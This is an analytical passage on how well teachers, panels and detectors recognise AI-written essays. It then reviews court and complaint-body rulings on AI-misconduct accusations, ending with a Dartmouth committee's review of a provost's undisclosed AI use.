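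Experienced teachers suspected good essays much more often than weak ones. They flagged 64.5% of ChatGPT's good essays, but also 37% of the students' good essays, a likelihood ratio of only 1.7. They flagged 11% of ChatGPT's deliberately weak essays and 17% of the students' weak ones, so their suspicion of a weak essay was no evidence that ChatGPT had written it. A teacher who suspects essays that seem too good for a student will catch some cheats but also accuse many of the best writers.

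Waltzer, Cox and Heyman (2023) made the task easier by showing essays in pairs, one by a high school student and one by ChatGPT. Teachers identified the ChatGPT essay 70% of the time and students 62%. The teachers did worse when the student's essay was especially well written, according to UC San Diego's *ChatGPT Tricks Teachers*.

Newer studies mostly agree. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that only two of 24 results on text were clearly above chance. Among the other results, 60 trainee teachers judged 49.9% of essays correctly, and 17 people who read medical school applications judged 56% of personal statements correctly. But the review treats the number of readers as the sample size, however many texts each one judged. By this method, even the 97% and 99% accuracy of two people who rated applications to a physical therapy programme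 is not clearly above chance.

The admissions study by Isley and colleagues also tested five admissions officers on up to 100 essays from 2023 and 2024. The officers' ratings put a randomly chosen AI essay and human essay in the right order about 70% of the time. One officer gave nearly every essay the same rating. When an officer leaned towards "AI", GPTZero also labelled the essay as AI in 68% of cases. GPTZero's labels don't prove who wrote an essay, but they had a very low false-positive rate on this programme's older essays.

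These officers accused nobody, but their suspicions may still have kept some applicants from being admitted. They gave lower marks to essays they believed were machine-written, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the essays' quality and GPTZero's results. In the real admissions rounds of 2023 and 2024, each flagged essay was associated with a drop of about 1.5 percentage points in the chance of admission, compared with similar applicants. An honest applicant whose prose sounds machine-written could lose marks this way without a chance to respond.

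Practice with chatbots may explain why Russell's experts did so much better, but the evidence is mixed. Waltzer and colleagues found that experience with ChatGPT didn't help, though in early 2023 nobody had much. In a Czech experiment from 2025, people who used AI more often weren't significantly better at spotting machine text. It used passages of about 100 words and asked about AI use in general, whereas Russell's experts read whole articles and worked with machine prose for a living. A school therefore can't assume that a colleague who often uses ChatGPT is an expert reader.

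### Sure and wrong

A reader is well calibrated if their confidence matches their accuracy, so that they are right about 95% of the time when they say they are 95% sure. A teacher who is 95% sure of every verdict but right only 60% of the time would expect one mistake in 20 verdicts but make eight on average.

A panel will badly misjudge the evidence if it believes a teacher who claims 95% accuracy in recognising machine text but achieves only 60%. If the teacher is equally accurate on human and machine text, 95% accuracy would give a likelihood ratio of 19, but 60% gives only 1.5. At a base rate of 5%, a ratio of 19 would raise the probability of machine authorship to 50%, while a ratio of 1.5 would raise it to about 7%.

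A reader's confidence can be a poor guide to whether a text is machine-generated. In a Czech experiment reported in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), Milička, Marklová and colleagues showed 254 people pairs of passages, one written by a person and the other by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half of the participants were told after each pair whether they had been right. They got 65% of pairs right, compared with 55% for the others. Participants without feedback did worst when they were most confident, and were right less than half the time when they rated their confidence at the top of the seven-point scale. This problem largely disappeared among those who received feedback.

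| Readers | Correct verdicts | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trainee teachers (Fleckenstein and colleagues) | 45% of machine texts, 54% of human texts | 77% |
| Experienced teachers (Fleckenstein and colleagues) | 38% of machine texts, 73% of human texts | 80% |
| Inexperienced readers (Russell and colleagues) | 57% of machine texts, 48% of human texts | 4.0 out of 5 |
| Experienced readers, first batch (Russell and colleagues) | 93% of machine texts, 97% of human texts | 4.4 out of 5 |
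| Without feedback (Milička and colleagues) | 55% of pairs | 4.3 out of 7 |
| With feedback (Milička and colleagues) | 65% of pairs | 4.2 out of 7 |

Within each experiment, readers who were good at recognising machine text sounded about as sure as those who were bad at it. A misconduct panel therefore can't tell which kind of reader a teacher is from the claim "I've been teaching for twenty years and I know a chatbot when I see one."

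People's confidence is sometimes a guide to their accuracy. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), which tested people on real and AI-generated photographs, accuracy rose from about 30% at low confidence to 82% at the highest level. Teachers may find it hard to learn how far to trust their judgement of text, because they seldom find out whether they were right. A confession confirms their suspicion, but a denial doesn't show that they were wrong, and nobody tells them about the machine-generated essays they missed.

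An instructor might ask a chatbot instead, but chatbots differ in calibration too. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested language models on naming the author of a text, a harder task than telling human from machine. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 gave a wrong name with at least 80% confidence in 0.3% of its answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reported an average confidence of 43% but was right 5% of the time.

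### Favoured words, dashes and lists of three

Russell's experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations. Typical giveaways were words such as "crucial" and "testament". They mentioned sentence structure in 36%, such as "not only ... but also" or always listing three things. They also noticed quotations in which every speaker sounded the same. Wikipedia's editors keep a public list of similar signs.

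A feature that is very common in machine text is still weak evidence if people also use it often. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of machine essays and 30% of human essays contain a list of three. The likelihood ratio is 2, which at a base rate of 5% raises the probability of machine authorship to just under 10%. Three such signs would have a combined ratio of 8 if they were independent, but they may not be, since a student who learned to write formal five-paragraph essays may well show all three.

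Almost a third of the experts' explanations for wrongly flagging human writing as machine-generated mentioned vocabulary, typically because a journalist had used a word like "delve" or "crucial".

Some tells are specific to certain models. In the same study, about two-thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned someone called Emily or Sarah, but those by o1-pro tended to use the names of real people. Tells can also change over time. In early 2025 the experts treated dashes as a sign of a human writer because the machine articles tended not to use them, but the long dash has since become one of the best-known supposed signs of a chatbot.

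Readers also sometimes disagree on what a feature means. In *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence* (2023), some participants took good structure as a sign of AI and others as a sign of a person. The Czech readers tended to assume that the more readable passage was the human one, and were often wrong. According to TESOL's *(How) Can I Tell If ChatGPT Wrote My Students’ Assignments?*, many teachers treat mistakes as proof of a student author, which makes careful writing suspicious.

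Forensic linguists sometimes identify authors by style. Mikros describes how twelve expressions, including "at any rate" and "presumably", linked the Unabomber's manifesto to the letters and essays of Ted Kaczynski. None of the twelve was remarkable alone, but the combination was evidence because investigators were comparing the manifesto with one man's known writing. An instructor who compares an essay with the same student's supervised work is doing something similar. Checking the essay against a general list of chatbot words is different, because the list contains no information about how that student normally writes.

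Human writing may also be becoming more like machine writing. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a detector flagged 6.6% of the text by students in the group without AI access. Some of them may have used AI anyway, and some flags were probably false. The researchers also suggest that some students naturally write like a chatbot, and cite evidence that people exposed to language models start using words typical of those models in speech. If a word appears in 60% of machine essays, and the proportion of human essays containing it rises from 10% to 30%, its likelihood ratio falls from 6 to 2 even though the models haven't changed.

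Some writers deliberately avoid the style of machine text. TechSpot's *Students are learning to write for AI detectors, not for humans* describes a student whose essay scored 18% on an AI checker. The student replaced "devoid" with "without", and the score fell to zero. As more people do this, the absence of signs of machine text becomes weaker evidence of a human author.

### A second opinion that follows the score

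An instructor whose detector flags an essay often asks a colleague to read it too. If the colleague knows about the flag, their opinion isn't independent of it. Itiel Dror's experiments suggested the same danger with fingerprint examiners. The tendency to trust a machine's output too much is called automation bias.

Suppose a colleague reads as well as an average member of Russell's panel, catching 87% of machine texts and wrongly flagging 6% of human ones. If a detector's flag has already raised the probability of machine authorship to 83%, this colleague's agreement would raise it to about 99%, provided the colleague's errors are independent of the detector's. But if the colleague knows about the flag, defers to it half the time and judges independently otherwise, they would agree with 93.5% of correct flags and 53% of false ones. The likelihood ratio would fall from about 15 to 1.8, and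 their agreement would raise the probability only to 89%.

Experiments show that people rely on ChatGPT's advice when judging whether a text is machine-written. *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024) asked students in Japan to estimate how much of a news article a person had written. The students then saw an estimate from ChatGPT or from another participant and could revise their own. They gave more weight to ChatGPT's estimates, and improved mainly when they followed good advice. A follow-up, *Paying AI to Detect AI* (Fu and Hanaki, 2025), found that people would pay more for a ChatGPT-based detector than for help from their peers, although the detector didn't help them more and the peers were better on articles by GPT-4o.

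Knowing how accurate an AI adviser is can help people use its advice. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people tried to spot lies with the help of an AI adviser. A poor adviser lowered their accuracy only when they didn't know how good it was. A colleague who has to see a detector's score should therefore also see its error rates.

An experiment in Greece studied how teachers judge marks rather than authorship. It gave more than 1,300 teachers student work with a deliberately wrong mark, which they believed an AI system or a colleague had given, PsyPost reports. Teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh mark if they believed it came from AI, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*. None of these studies ran the most useful experiment, which would show teachers the same essays with a high, a low or no detector score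 and compare their verdicts.

Suspicion can also affect how a reader judges the writing itself. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) describes an experiment with German theses in which evaluators preferred texts labelled "human" to identical texts labelled "AI", even when the labels were false.

Knowing the writer can also bias a teacher who expects little of a student and then receives good work. But the teacher may know something relevant, such as how the student wrote in last week's exam. The teacher could use that information and avoid the bias by giving a colleague the disputed essay and supervised work by several students, all without names, and asking which student's writing the essay most resembles.

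### What better procedures would cost

The easiest improvement is to have the second reader judge the disputed essay without seeing the writer's name or the detector's score. If the essay is mixed with nine unflagged ones, reading all ten at ten minutes each takes less than two hours. Blind reading doesn't remove errors that the reader shares with the detector, since the same stock phrases may mislead both.

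A school could test how well a teacher recognises machine text by mixing essays from before ChatGPT with machine-written answers to the same questions and counting the teacher's errors. A teacher who flags none of 60 old essays probably has a false-positive rate below 5%. Showing a rate below 1%, the standard for a detector, would take 300 old essays, or about 50 hours of reading at ten minutes each, plus the time to read the machine essays. The test would have to be split into sessions, because *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), a study of news texts, found that accuracy fell after about 30 items and readers increasingly answered "fake". The same fatigue could affect someone marking a large class.

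Readers who know they are being tested may also take more care than usual. Researchers at the University of Reading avoided this problem by submitting AI-written work under invented student names without telling the markers. The markers missed 94% of it, according to EdTech Chronicle. Such a test measures sensitivity under real conditions, but a school would also have to plant human-written essays to learn how often markers suspect the wrong person.

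The Czech results suggest that a test also trains readers if it gives them the right answer after each text. Schools would have to repeat the test as models change, though. Russell's experts read text from models that are now two years old, and one of the five had already failed on text from o1-pro.

A majority vote among several readers reduces mistakes only if the individual readers are accurate. If five readers each have a false-positive rate of 5.6% and make independent errors, the chance that at least three of them wrongly flag the same essay is about 0.2%. With five of Russell's inexperienced readers, who wrongly flagged about 52% of human-written articles, it would be 54%. Panel members also need to vote before they discuss the essay, because one confident colleague can sway the rest.

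Russell and colleagues paid each reader $2 per article. At that rate, a panel of five would cost $10 per essay, or about $1.5 million for the 148,547 pieces of work that Washington State University scanned in one term. That was a freelance rate for short articles, and lecturers' time costs more. A school could still afford a panel for the few cases that might end in a penalty, if it can find five people who have passed the test.

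## What courts and complaint bodies have required of schools

A student who thinks a school has wrongly found them guilty of using AI can sometimes take the case to a court or an independent complaints body. These bodies mostly check how the school reached its decision and rarely try to establish who wrote the text, so they can rule for a student who used a chatbot or against one who didn't.

### A score of 100% at Adelphi University

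Orion Newby enrolled at Adelphi University, a private university in New York State, in August 2024. He is autistic and joined a support programme, where a tutor helped him with an essay for a world civilisation course. Turnitin's detector scored the essay as 100% AI-generated. The professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero and reported Newby to the university, alleging that he had generated it with Grammarly.

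Newby denied this in writing the same day. He cited two other detectors his parents had tried, ZeroGPT and one made by Grammarly, which both put the chance of AI writing at 0%. Oelze wrote in his report that Newby told him he had used Grammarly, but that AI had not fabricated the essay.

In early December the academic integrity officer, Michael Lacombe, notified Newby that he was responsible for a violation and had to attend a plagiarism workshop. Oelze then emailed Newby that he had expected Lacombe's office to make its own decision, but the system seemed to find students responsible by default unless they contested the claim a second time. Newby appealed to Lacombe, who rejected the appeal two days later and said a group of faculty had found Oelze's evidence sufficient.

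Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, annulled the finding and ordered the university to remove it from Newby's record. Marber, a judge in a New York trial court, gave four reasons:

1. Oelze's email undermined his own accusation, and the university had no other basis for its finding.
2. Adelphi did not let Newby bring an adviser of his choice, which its code of conduct promises. The university argued that only its separate academic integrity code applied, but nothing in the code of conduct excludes such cases.
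3. Lacombe rejected the appeal without considering the two contrary detector results, although the code promises a "meaningful opportunity to be heard".
4. The same person made the finding and heard the appeal, which made the right to appeal meaningless.

Marber does not discuss how often Turnitin is wrong or decide whether Newby used AI. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* incorrectly reports that the court found he had not used AI to cheat. Steptoe's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, a law firm's summary, mentions a misconduct hearing, but the ruling describes only the faculty review that Lacombe cited.

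The contrary results could have mattered a great deal. The invented detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% gives a clean result to 99% of human texts and 10% of machine texts, so a clean result is about ten times as likely if a person wrote the essay. At a base rate of 5%, one flag raises the probability of machine authorship to 83%, and a clean result from an equally good, independent detector then lowers it to 32%.

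Real detectors are not independent, and nobody had shown that the two free ones were as good as Turnitin's. A family can also keep trying detectors until one gives a favourable result. Lacombe could therefore have had good reasons to give the results little weight, but he had to consider them.

The ruling doesn't bind other courts. A university could also avoid most of these problems without improving its evidence. It could allow an adviser, send appeals to a second officer, write a paragraph about the student's own detector results, and still punish the student because of a score of 100%.

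### Why the judge did not decide who wrote the essay

New York courts give private universities wide discretion over discipline. As Marber explains, a judge asks whether the university acted arbitrarily, meaning without a sound basis in reason or the facts, and whether it substantially followed its own rules. The question about rules helped Newby because Adelphi had promised its students a lot in writing. A student at a university that promises less would have a weaker case.

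Students at US public schools and universities can also rely on the Constitution's guarantee of due process. A procedural claim concerns whether the school told the student about the accusation and gave them a fair chance to answer it. In a substantive claim, the student must show that the school's conduct "shocks the conscience", which for an academic decision means bad faith or a substantial departure from accepted academic norms.

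Suppose a panel thinks it 60% likely that a student used AI, and a judge reading the same file thinks it 40% likely. The judge would clear the student if deciding the case afresh, but under deferential review would uphold the finding if a reasonable panel could have reached it.

One argument for deference is that teachers know the subject and the student better than a judge does. Another is that intervening could encourage a wave of lawsuits over routine discipline, which concerned the court in the Hingham case described below, according to LCW's *Court Upholds Public School’s Discipline for Student’s AI Use*, a law firm's summary. The drawback is that a detector's score can pass through a campus hearing, an internal appeal and a lawsuit without anyone asking for its error rate.

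### Exam answers that resembled ChatGPT's

Haishan Yang, a doctoral student in health economics at the University of Minnesota, took an eight-hour qualifying exam in August 2024. The rules allowed course materials but not AI. LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University’s Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025) says the graders became suspicious because his answers seemed inconsistent with his earlier writing and contained ideas the course had not covered. They put the exam questions to ChatGPT and found near-identical examples and phrasing, including several exact matches. According to Minnesota Daily, they also noticed an acronym that was not in the preparatory reading.

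Yang denied using AI in the exam and sent the university a 35-page response. At a formal hearing, he had an advocate who could question witnesses. The panel of faculty and students unanimously found it more likely than not that he had used AI, and the university expelled him.

Brown (2026) reports in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* that the university introduced an AI-probability score over Yang's objection, but the panel did not rely on detector evidence. The panel trusted the graders' ability to recognise machine text. It also pointed to irrelevant sources and missing citations in the exam, and to Yang's repeated excuses and inconsistent testimony.

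A federal court dismissed Yang's lawsuit in October 2025. It held that the university had given him notice and a fair hearing, and that judges should step in only in "truly egregious and extraordinary" circumstances. In February 2026 the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion because substantial evidence supported the finding. Some of Yang's other cases were still open then. He alleges that one of the professors modified parts of the evidence.

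A comparison with ChatGPT's answers is better evidence than an impression alone, because a panel can read the two texts side by side. But the resemblance counts against Yang only if it is closer than would be expected without AI use. All the candidates had the same questions and could consult the same materials, and people answering a standard question tend to use the same examples. The graders could have tested whether the resemblance was unusual by comparing ChatGPT's output with the other candidates' answers, or with answers from exams before 2022.

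The number of outputs also matters, because someone who generates 20 answers will find more chance matches than someone who generates one. Yang's advocate tried to generate new answers during the hearing, but the chair stopped the demonstration because the panel does not create new evidence. Ideally, each side would have submitted its prompts and all the resulting outputs beforehand.

The panel's trust in the graders is harder to defend, since most teachers are poor at recognising machine text. The Minnesota graders may have been much better, especially in their own field, but nobody had tested this. The court did not have to ask for such a test because its review was deferential.

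### Fifty-two minutes and two invented books

In the Massachusetts case *Harris v. Adams*, the school had evidence of how a student had produced his text. The student, then in his third year at Hingham High School, and a partner made a documentary about the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar for a history course. *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Levenson, 2024) describes what happened after Turnitin flagged parts of their script.

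The teacher, Susan Petrie, checked the document's revision history. It showed that the student had spent about 52 minutes in the document, while others had spent seven to nine hours on theirs, and that large portions of the script had been pasted in. The first footnote cited a book on basketball by "Robert Lee" and the third a book by "Jane Doe", neither of which exists. When the head of social studies asked about the script, the student admitted that he had copied into it text generated by Grammarly. In a later meeting he described the prompt he had used.

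This evidence also covers conduct, which a score cannot. The class could use AI to find ideas, but Petrie says she told the students not to use it for their notes or scripts. The handbook forbade "unauthorized use of technology", though the family argued that the rules were unclear because it did not mention AI. The student had also attended a lesson on using AI only with permission and citing it. The script cited several sources but no AI tool.

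The Hingham student received zeros on two of the project's six parts and a Saturday detention, but was allowed to start again alone. His parents went to court to have the detention removed from his record and his course grade raised from a C-plus to a B. Levenson, a federal magistrate judge, refused to order these changes while the lawsuit was pending. The judge's findings are therefore preliminary, and the family's lawyer said the case would continue (Meyer, 2024, *Judge denies motion for preliminary injunction in AI case involving Hingham student*).

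The finding hardly depends on the detector, because the pasted text, the nonexistent books and the admission would support it even if Turnitin had a false-positive rate of 20%. The revision history could have helped the student instead if it had shown eight hours of drafting.

The details of this student's admission make it more credible. A school can pressure a frightened teenager into an admission, but a student who had only given in to pressure would have had trouble describing a prompt that fitted the text.

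### What the English and Welsh adjudicator looks for

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) reviews student complaints about universities in England and Wales. Like the American courts, it does not usually decide whether a student used AI, but it examines the university's reasoning in more detail and often recommends that the university reconsider the case. In July 2025 it published guidance and six summaries of complaints involving AI, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*.

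In one of these cases, an autistic student received a zero for an essay. OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* accepts that the disciplinary panel had read the essay closely and had not relied on the detector alone. The OIA still upheld the complaint, because the panel had not properly considered the student's notes and planning or explained its decision. The panel had also compared the essay with earlier work without showing the student everything it used. When the university reconsidered the case, it found no misconduct.

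Another essay by the same student had been flagged before, and the university had agreed that no AI was involved. A panel should take such a history seriously, because a detector can wrongly flag the same student repeatedly.

Another university punished an international student partly because of a confession that does not appear in the record. The panel said that the student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) found that the transcript of the oral exam mentioned only a Google search for synonyms. The university had not asked for drafts, although its procedures said it would, and had not considered whether Turnitin might be less reliable for second-language writers. The OIA upheld this part of the complaint but accepted a separate finding that the student had received too much help from another person.

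A third university relied only on an oral exam. The student had done badly, but said that a long time had passed since the coursework was due. The examiners had asked about the subject and not about how the student had written the assignment, and the university had shared none of its evidence beforehand. The OIA upheld the student's complaint.

Invented references were also less conclusive in one OIA case than in Hingham. A postgraduate who had submitted an essay with such references said they had recorded their sources wrongly, and supplied the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. The university still found against the student, giving the false references a lot of weight. It offered to reconsider after the OIA raised concerns that it had not explained why it rejected the student's evidence.

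A panel can often test such an explanation by looking for a real source behind each false reference. A wrong year or a muddled title points to careless notes, but it is much harder to explain a reference that gives an author, publisher and year for a book that never existed.

The OIA did not uphold a complaint from a student who had told examiners that AI helped write their dissertation. The university had also considered draft notes and the student's written and spoken responses, and its policy clearly required students to acknowledge AI use. In the sixth case, an MBA student ran the university's feedback on a dissertation through a detector and complained that it was partly machine-generated. The OIA did not uphold that complaint either.

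The OIA's *Casework note* puts the burden of proof on the university. It expects the university to tell the student in writing what they may have done wrong and to share all relevant evidence, including any detector report. Decision-makers should understand the strengths and limits of detectors and weigh a report against the other evidence. They should also ask how the student prepared the work and consider whether a disability or writing in a second language could explain the style.

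Six selected summaries cannot show how often universities get these cases wrong. The OIA receives few such complaints, and it suggests that students given a light penalty may not bother to complain. The OIA says in its report on 2025, *System under strain highlighted*, that AI was not an area of rapid growth in its casework.

### Prima facie proof in Germany

German administrative courts look more directly at whether the student cheated. In *Kein Zugang zu Masterstudium* (2023), the Munich administrative court (VG München) refused to order the Technical University of Munich to provisionally admit an applicant to a master's programme. A detector had marked 45% of his application essay as very probably machine-written. Two examiners then reviewed it and concluded he had used AI.

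The university had the burden of proof, but the court let it rely on prima facie proof (*Anscheinsbeweis*). For this, the facts must fit a typical pattern that, in general experience, supports the conclusion, and no circumstances may make an unusual explanation seriously possible. To defeat it, an applicant has to show that another explanation is seriously possible, not merely name one, so in practice some of the burden moves to him.

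The applicant argued that the detector was unreliable, but the court did not decide whether it was. It treated the score only as the reason for the examiners' review, and considered that review independent. He also complained that the university had not given him a proper hearing, but the court said that in this type of case it only had to decide whether he was entitled to a place. Some of the arguments that won Newby's case would therefore have been little use to him.

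The examiners considered the essay's tight structure, short, dense sentences and polished English unusual for someone with a bachelor's degree. The applicant said this amounted to accusing him of writing too well. The court accepted the examiners' experience without asking how often they wrongly suspected good essays, a mistake teachers commonly made in the Fleckenstein experiment.

The applicant's earlier essay was stronger evidence. He had applied to the same programme in May 2022, before ChatGPT existed, with an essay that used a much simpler vocabulary and was repetitive. The court noted that he did not explain the change. He could have said he worked harder on his second attempt, or asked someone to confirm how he wrote it.

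A second ruling, VG München's *Erfolgloser Eilantrag auf Zulassung zu einem Masterstudiengang* (2024), went against another applicant to the same university. The detector had marked 71% of his essay, and the examiners noticed that the marked passages were polished while the others contained mistakes. The applicant objected that a human check should work without the software's markings. He was right that the examiners' check was not independent, because they were comparing passages that the detector had separated for them.

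He also pointed out that a lack of errors had counted as suspicious in the first case, while errors counted as suspicious in his. The university replied that a single error proved nothing and that the contrast between passages was what mattered. The distinction is fair, but if both even and uneven styles can count as typical of machine use, an honest applicant will struggle to write an essay that looks innocent.

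Supervised work gives a better comparison. *KI in Prüfungen* (Schwarz, 2026) describes a Hamburg case from December 2025 in which a teacher compared an eighth-grader's English reading diary with the pupil's class test on the same topic. The test had simpler vocabulary and many grammar and spelling mistakes. The court held that using ChatGPT for the diary would have needed express permission.

German courts can also reject prima facie proof. The examining body must then prove cheating under the ordinary rules, and the candidate wins if doubt remains. Schwarz cites a 2024 ruling in Lower Saxony to this effect, about exam answers that were close to the examiners' model solution. In February 2026 the administrative court in Kassel classed unauthorised AI use as serious cheating in two cases, according to Hochschule Stralsund's *Einsatz von generativen KI-Systemen* (2026). One ruling is final,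 but the other, on a computer science student, was under appeal as of June.

### The cost of both kinds of mistake

Newby's penalty was a workshop, but it took 14 months and a lawsuit to clear his record. His parents hired a lawyer after they learned that a second alleged offence could mean expulsion, CBS News reports. The court did not award him the tuition fees and related costs he asked for. An innocent student has good reason to fight a workshop that goes on record as a first offence, even if the school may think of it as educational.

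One student whose complaint the OIA upheld at least in part had to retake a module and was due to lose 10% of their overall degree mark. The autistic student was dealing with anxiety, depression and a recent bereavement during the case, and felt unable to attend the panel.

Yang's expulsion ended his legal status as a foreign student, and he called it "a death penalty", according to MPR News' *‘A death penalty’* (2025). The finding against him stands, but an innocent student in his position would lose just as much. The panel needed only to find it more likely than not that he had used AI. Under that standard, a wrongful expulsion counts as no worse than a missed case.

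Students who are cleared may still change how they work. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that Leigh Burrell, a student at the University of Houston-Downtown, received a zero after Turnitin flagged an assignment. Her department restored her grade after she sent it 15 pages of time-stamped screenshots and notes. For a later assignment, she recorded her screen for 93 minutes as she wrote. Others change the writing itself, like the student in TechSpot's report.

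Undetected cheating harms people too. In Hingham, the student's classmates spent seven to nine hours on a task that he did in 52 minutes. Without the zeros on his notes and script, his grade for the year would have been a B-minus. German courts consider this a matter of equal treatment. In a 1972 ruling that Schwarz quotes, the Federal Administrative Court held that all exam candidates must have equal conditions, especially in the aids they can use.

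A degree is also evidence to employers and the public that its holder can do certain things. If enough graduates did not do the work, a degree becomes weaker evidence of any holder's ability, including those who did the work. Judging by how much AI-written work the University of Reading's markers missed, undetected cheating could be far more common than false findings.

An honest student who loses a prize or a job to someone who cheated rarely finds out, and so cannot complain. Courts and complaints bodies therefore see many more students who say they are innocent than students harmed by someone else's cheating. The OIA acknowledges that its complaints data cannot show how much AI use goes undetected. A university that set its policy only in response to appeals could protect accused students and neglect their classmates.

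### Should a score open an inquiry?

Turnitin advises instructors to treat a score as the start of a conversation, and the Hingham case shows how that can work. The flag led Petrie to the revision history, which gave the school a much better basis for its decision. If schools could not use scores even to prompt such checks, many would rely more on teachers' hunches, which usually have higher error rates than the best detectors.

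In a conversation with the student, a teacher who has just seen a score of 100% may mistake an ordinary answer for a confession. The English panel treated a remark about synonyms as an admission of AI use. Newby's comment about Grammarly went into the report against him, although many students use it only to correct spelling.

A school can reduce this risk by telling the student about the score before the meeting and writing down exactly what they say. It should also open the meeting with questions about how they wrote the essay, which an honest student can often answer by showing a draft. Advance notice could give a student time to prepare a false story, but that story would be hard to reconcile with a version history.

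### Should it count as evidence?

In *Heads we win, tails you lose*, Bassett and colleagues argue against using detectors in education. In a real case, nobody knows who wrote the essay, so a panel cannot check whether the detector was right. They therefore reject a score as proof and object to combining it with other signs that are just as hard to verify, such as an impression of the writing style. Newby's case fits the title because a score of 100% counted against him, while two scores of 0% did not count at all.

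The objection is right about a panel that treats several untested signs as if they confirmed one another. But it is too broad if it rules out every method whose answer nobody can check in the case at hand. Nobody can check a fingerprint match that way either, yet fingerprint matching is useful as evidence because its error rates have been measured. A detector can be useful for the same reason if independent researchers have tested it on similar writing.

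German universities take a position between the two. Universität Potsdam's *KI und Prüfungen* (2026) describes software as a way to discover cheating, not as evidence in its own right, although it can strengthen other indications. This lets a score affect the outcome without anyone saying by how much. It would be clearer to admit the score openly, with its error rate, and to consider any contrary results from the student equally.

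### What happens when a university bars scores

Some universities, including Vanderbilt and Washington State, have stopped using Turnitin's detector. This keeps panels from giving too much weight to a percentage they do not understand, and it spares students an automatic scan of everything they submit.

Banning detector scores does not stop accusations. Yang's panel reached its verdict without relying on a detector, partly because it trusted the graders to recognise machine text. When a chatbot has written all of a long English essay, a flag from Pangram or GPTZero is probably better evidence than a typical teacher's opinion. A university that bans detectors but still accepts teachers' opinions may therefore get a larger share of its accusations wrong, though it may also make fewer of them.

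A milder rule, which Washington State had before it dropped the detector, lets a panel consider a score but not rely on it alone. An accuser can easily get around this rule by adding that the essay "sounds like ChatGPT", an opinion the score may have influenced. The rule protects students only if the other evidence is independent of the score, such as a version history or an essay written under supervision.

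## How a Dartmouth committee judged AI use without a detector

A university that distrusts detector scores can look for records of how someone produced a text. In October 2026, a Dartmouth College committee found that Santiago Schnell, the provost and chief academic officer, had used AI in his published work without disclosing it. The committee relied mainly on chatbot logs and emails. Schnell is a mathematical biologist who has written about the limits of AI-text detectors.

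### From a newspaper screening to a resignation

The case began in August 2026, when the news site Semafor ran the detector Pangram on 310 guest articles from the previous month's *New York Times*, *Wall Street Journal* and *Washington Post*. Albergotti (2026), in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, reports that Pangram labelled ten of them "AI", meaning it attributed at least 80% of the text to a machine, and another 40 partly AI. If Pangram's error rates on old admissions essays also held for newspaper columns, about four to eight of these 50 flags would be false, nearly all of them "partly AI" results.

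Schnell's *Post* column about AI cheating at universities scored 100%. He told Semafor the thinking was his own and that he had used ChatGPT to "refine a few arguments" and check the grammar. He also said the *Post* had edited the piece several times, and that detectors are biased against non-native English speakers like him.

The student newspaper then checked more of his work. The Dartmouth's *Op-eds, academic articles by Provost Santiago Schnell flagged as ‘AI-written’* (2026) gives a median score of 96% for the nine articles he published that year, so at least five scored 96% or higher. The reporters also tested writing from before ChatGPT's release, and the detector classified it as human, according to ABC News. Schnell was already writing in a second language then, so this was a useful check on the claim of bias. The results don't show whether a chatbot wrote the recent articles or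 reworded his drafts.

Schnell replied by email that he used AI for things like copyediting and clarity, but developed the arguments himself and took responsibility for the final text. The reporters ran the email through Pangram too, and it scored 100%. The Floating Continent's *Credit Where Credit is Due* (2026) quotes his explanation that he had written a draft, accepted several of an AI tool's suggestions, "including reworded sentences", and made minor changes. If that is true, a message can score 100% even when a person wrote the draft and a chatbot only edited it.

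On 25 September Dartmouth's president, Sian Beilock, appointed a committee to review Schnell's AI use. It reported on 27 October, and Schnell resigned the next day, less than two weeks before faculty leaders were due to hold a no-confidence vote (timing from Palmer (2026), *Dartmouth Provost Resigns Over AI Use*).

### How the committee chose its evidence

The committee consisted of four Dartmouth professors and a member of the college's board of trustees. Dartmouth's *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026) lists the four questions Beilock asked them: whether Schnell had met his publishers' rules on AI, how he had used it, whether he had been honest about it, and whether he had broken Dartmouth policy. The committee did not use Pangram or any other AI tool to answer these questions.

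Schnell had published at least 30 pieces since joining Dartmouth in July 2025, and his CV listed seven more as forthcoming. The committee considered only published work of which he was the sole or lead author. It then concentrated on pieces that met three conditions:

1. The publisher barred AI or required authors to disclose it when Schnell submitted the piece.
2. There was a record of his AI use, either in his own messages or in the logs of Claude, the chatbot that Dartmouth provides.
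3. The published piece had no disclosure, or an incomplete one.

Each condition supplies something a detector's score lacks. The publisher's policy establishes which rule applied, the record shows what the author asked a machine to do, and the missing disclosure is the breach itself. The accusation was also narrower than "a machine wrote this", because the committee had to show only that Schnell failed to declare a use of AI that he was supposed to declare. It didn't need to work out what share of the words came from a model.

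The committee identified violations in at least two pieces. One was a paper in the journal *ChemSystemsChem*, which Schnell had revised after peer reviewers asked for major changes. According to the committee, he used Claude to edit the manuscript substantially, fix errors in computer code and generate figures. In one prompt he gave Claude the paper's source files and wrote, "Please make the corrections to the files, and the repo" (the folder containing the paper's code). He asked Claude to tell him what it had changed so he could look it over. The journal required authors to disclose this kind of use, and he had not.

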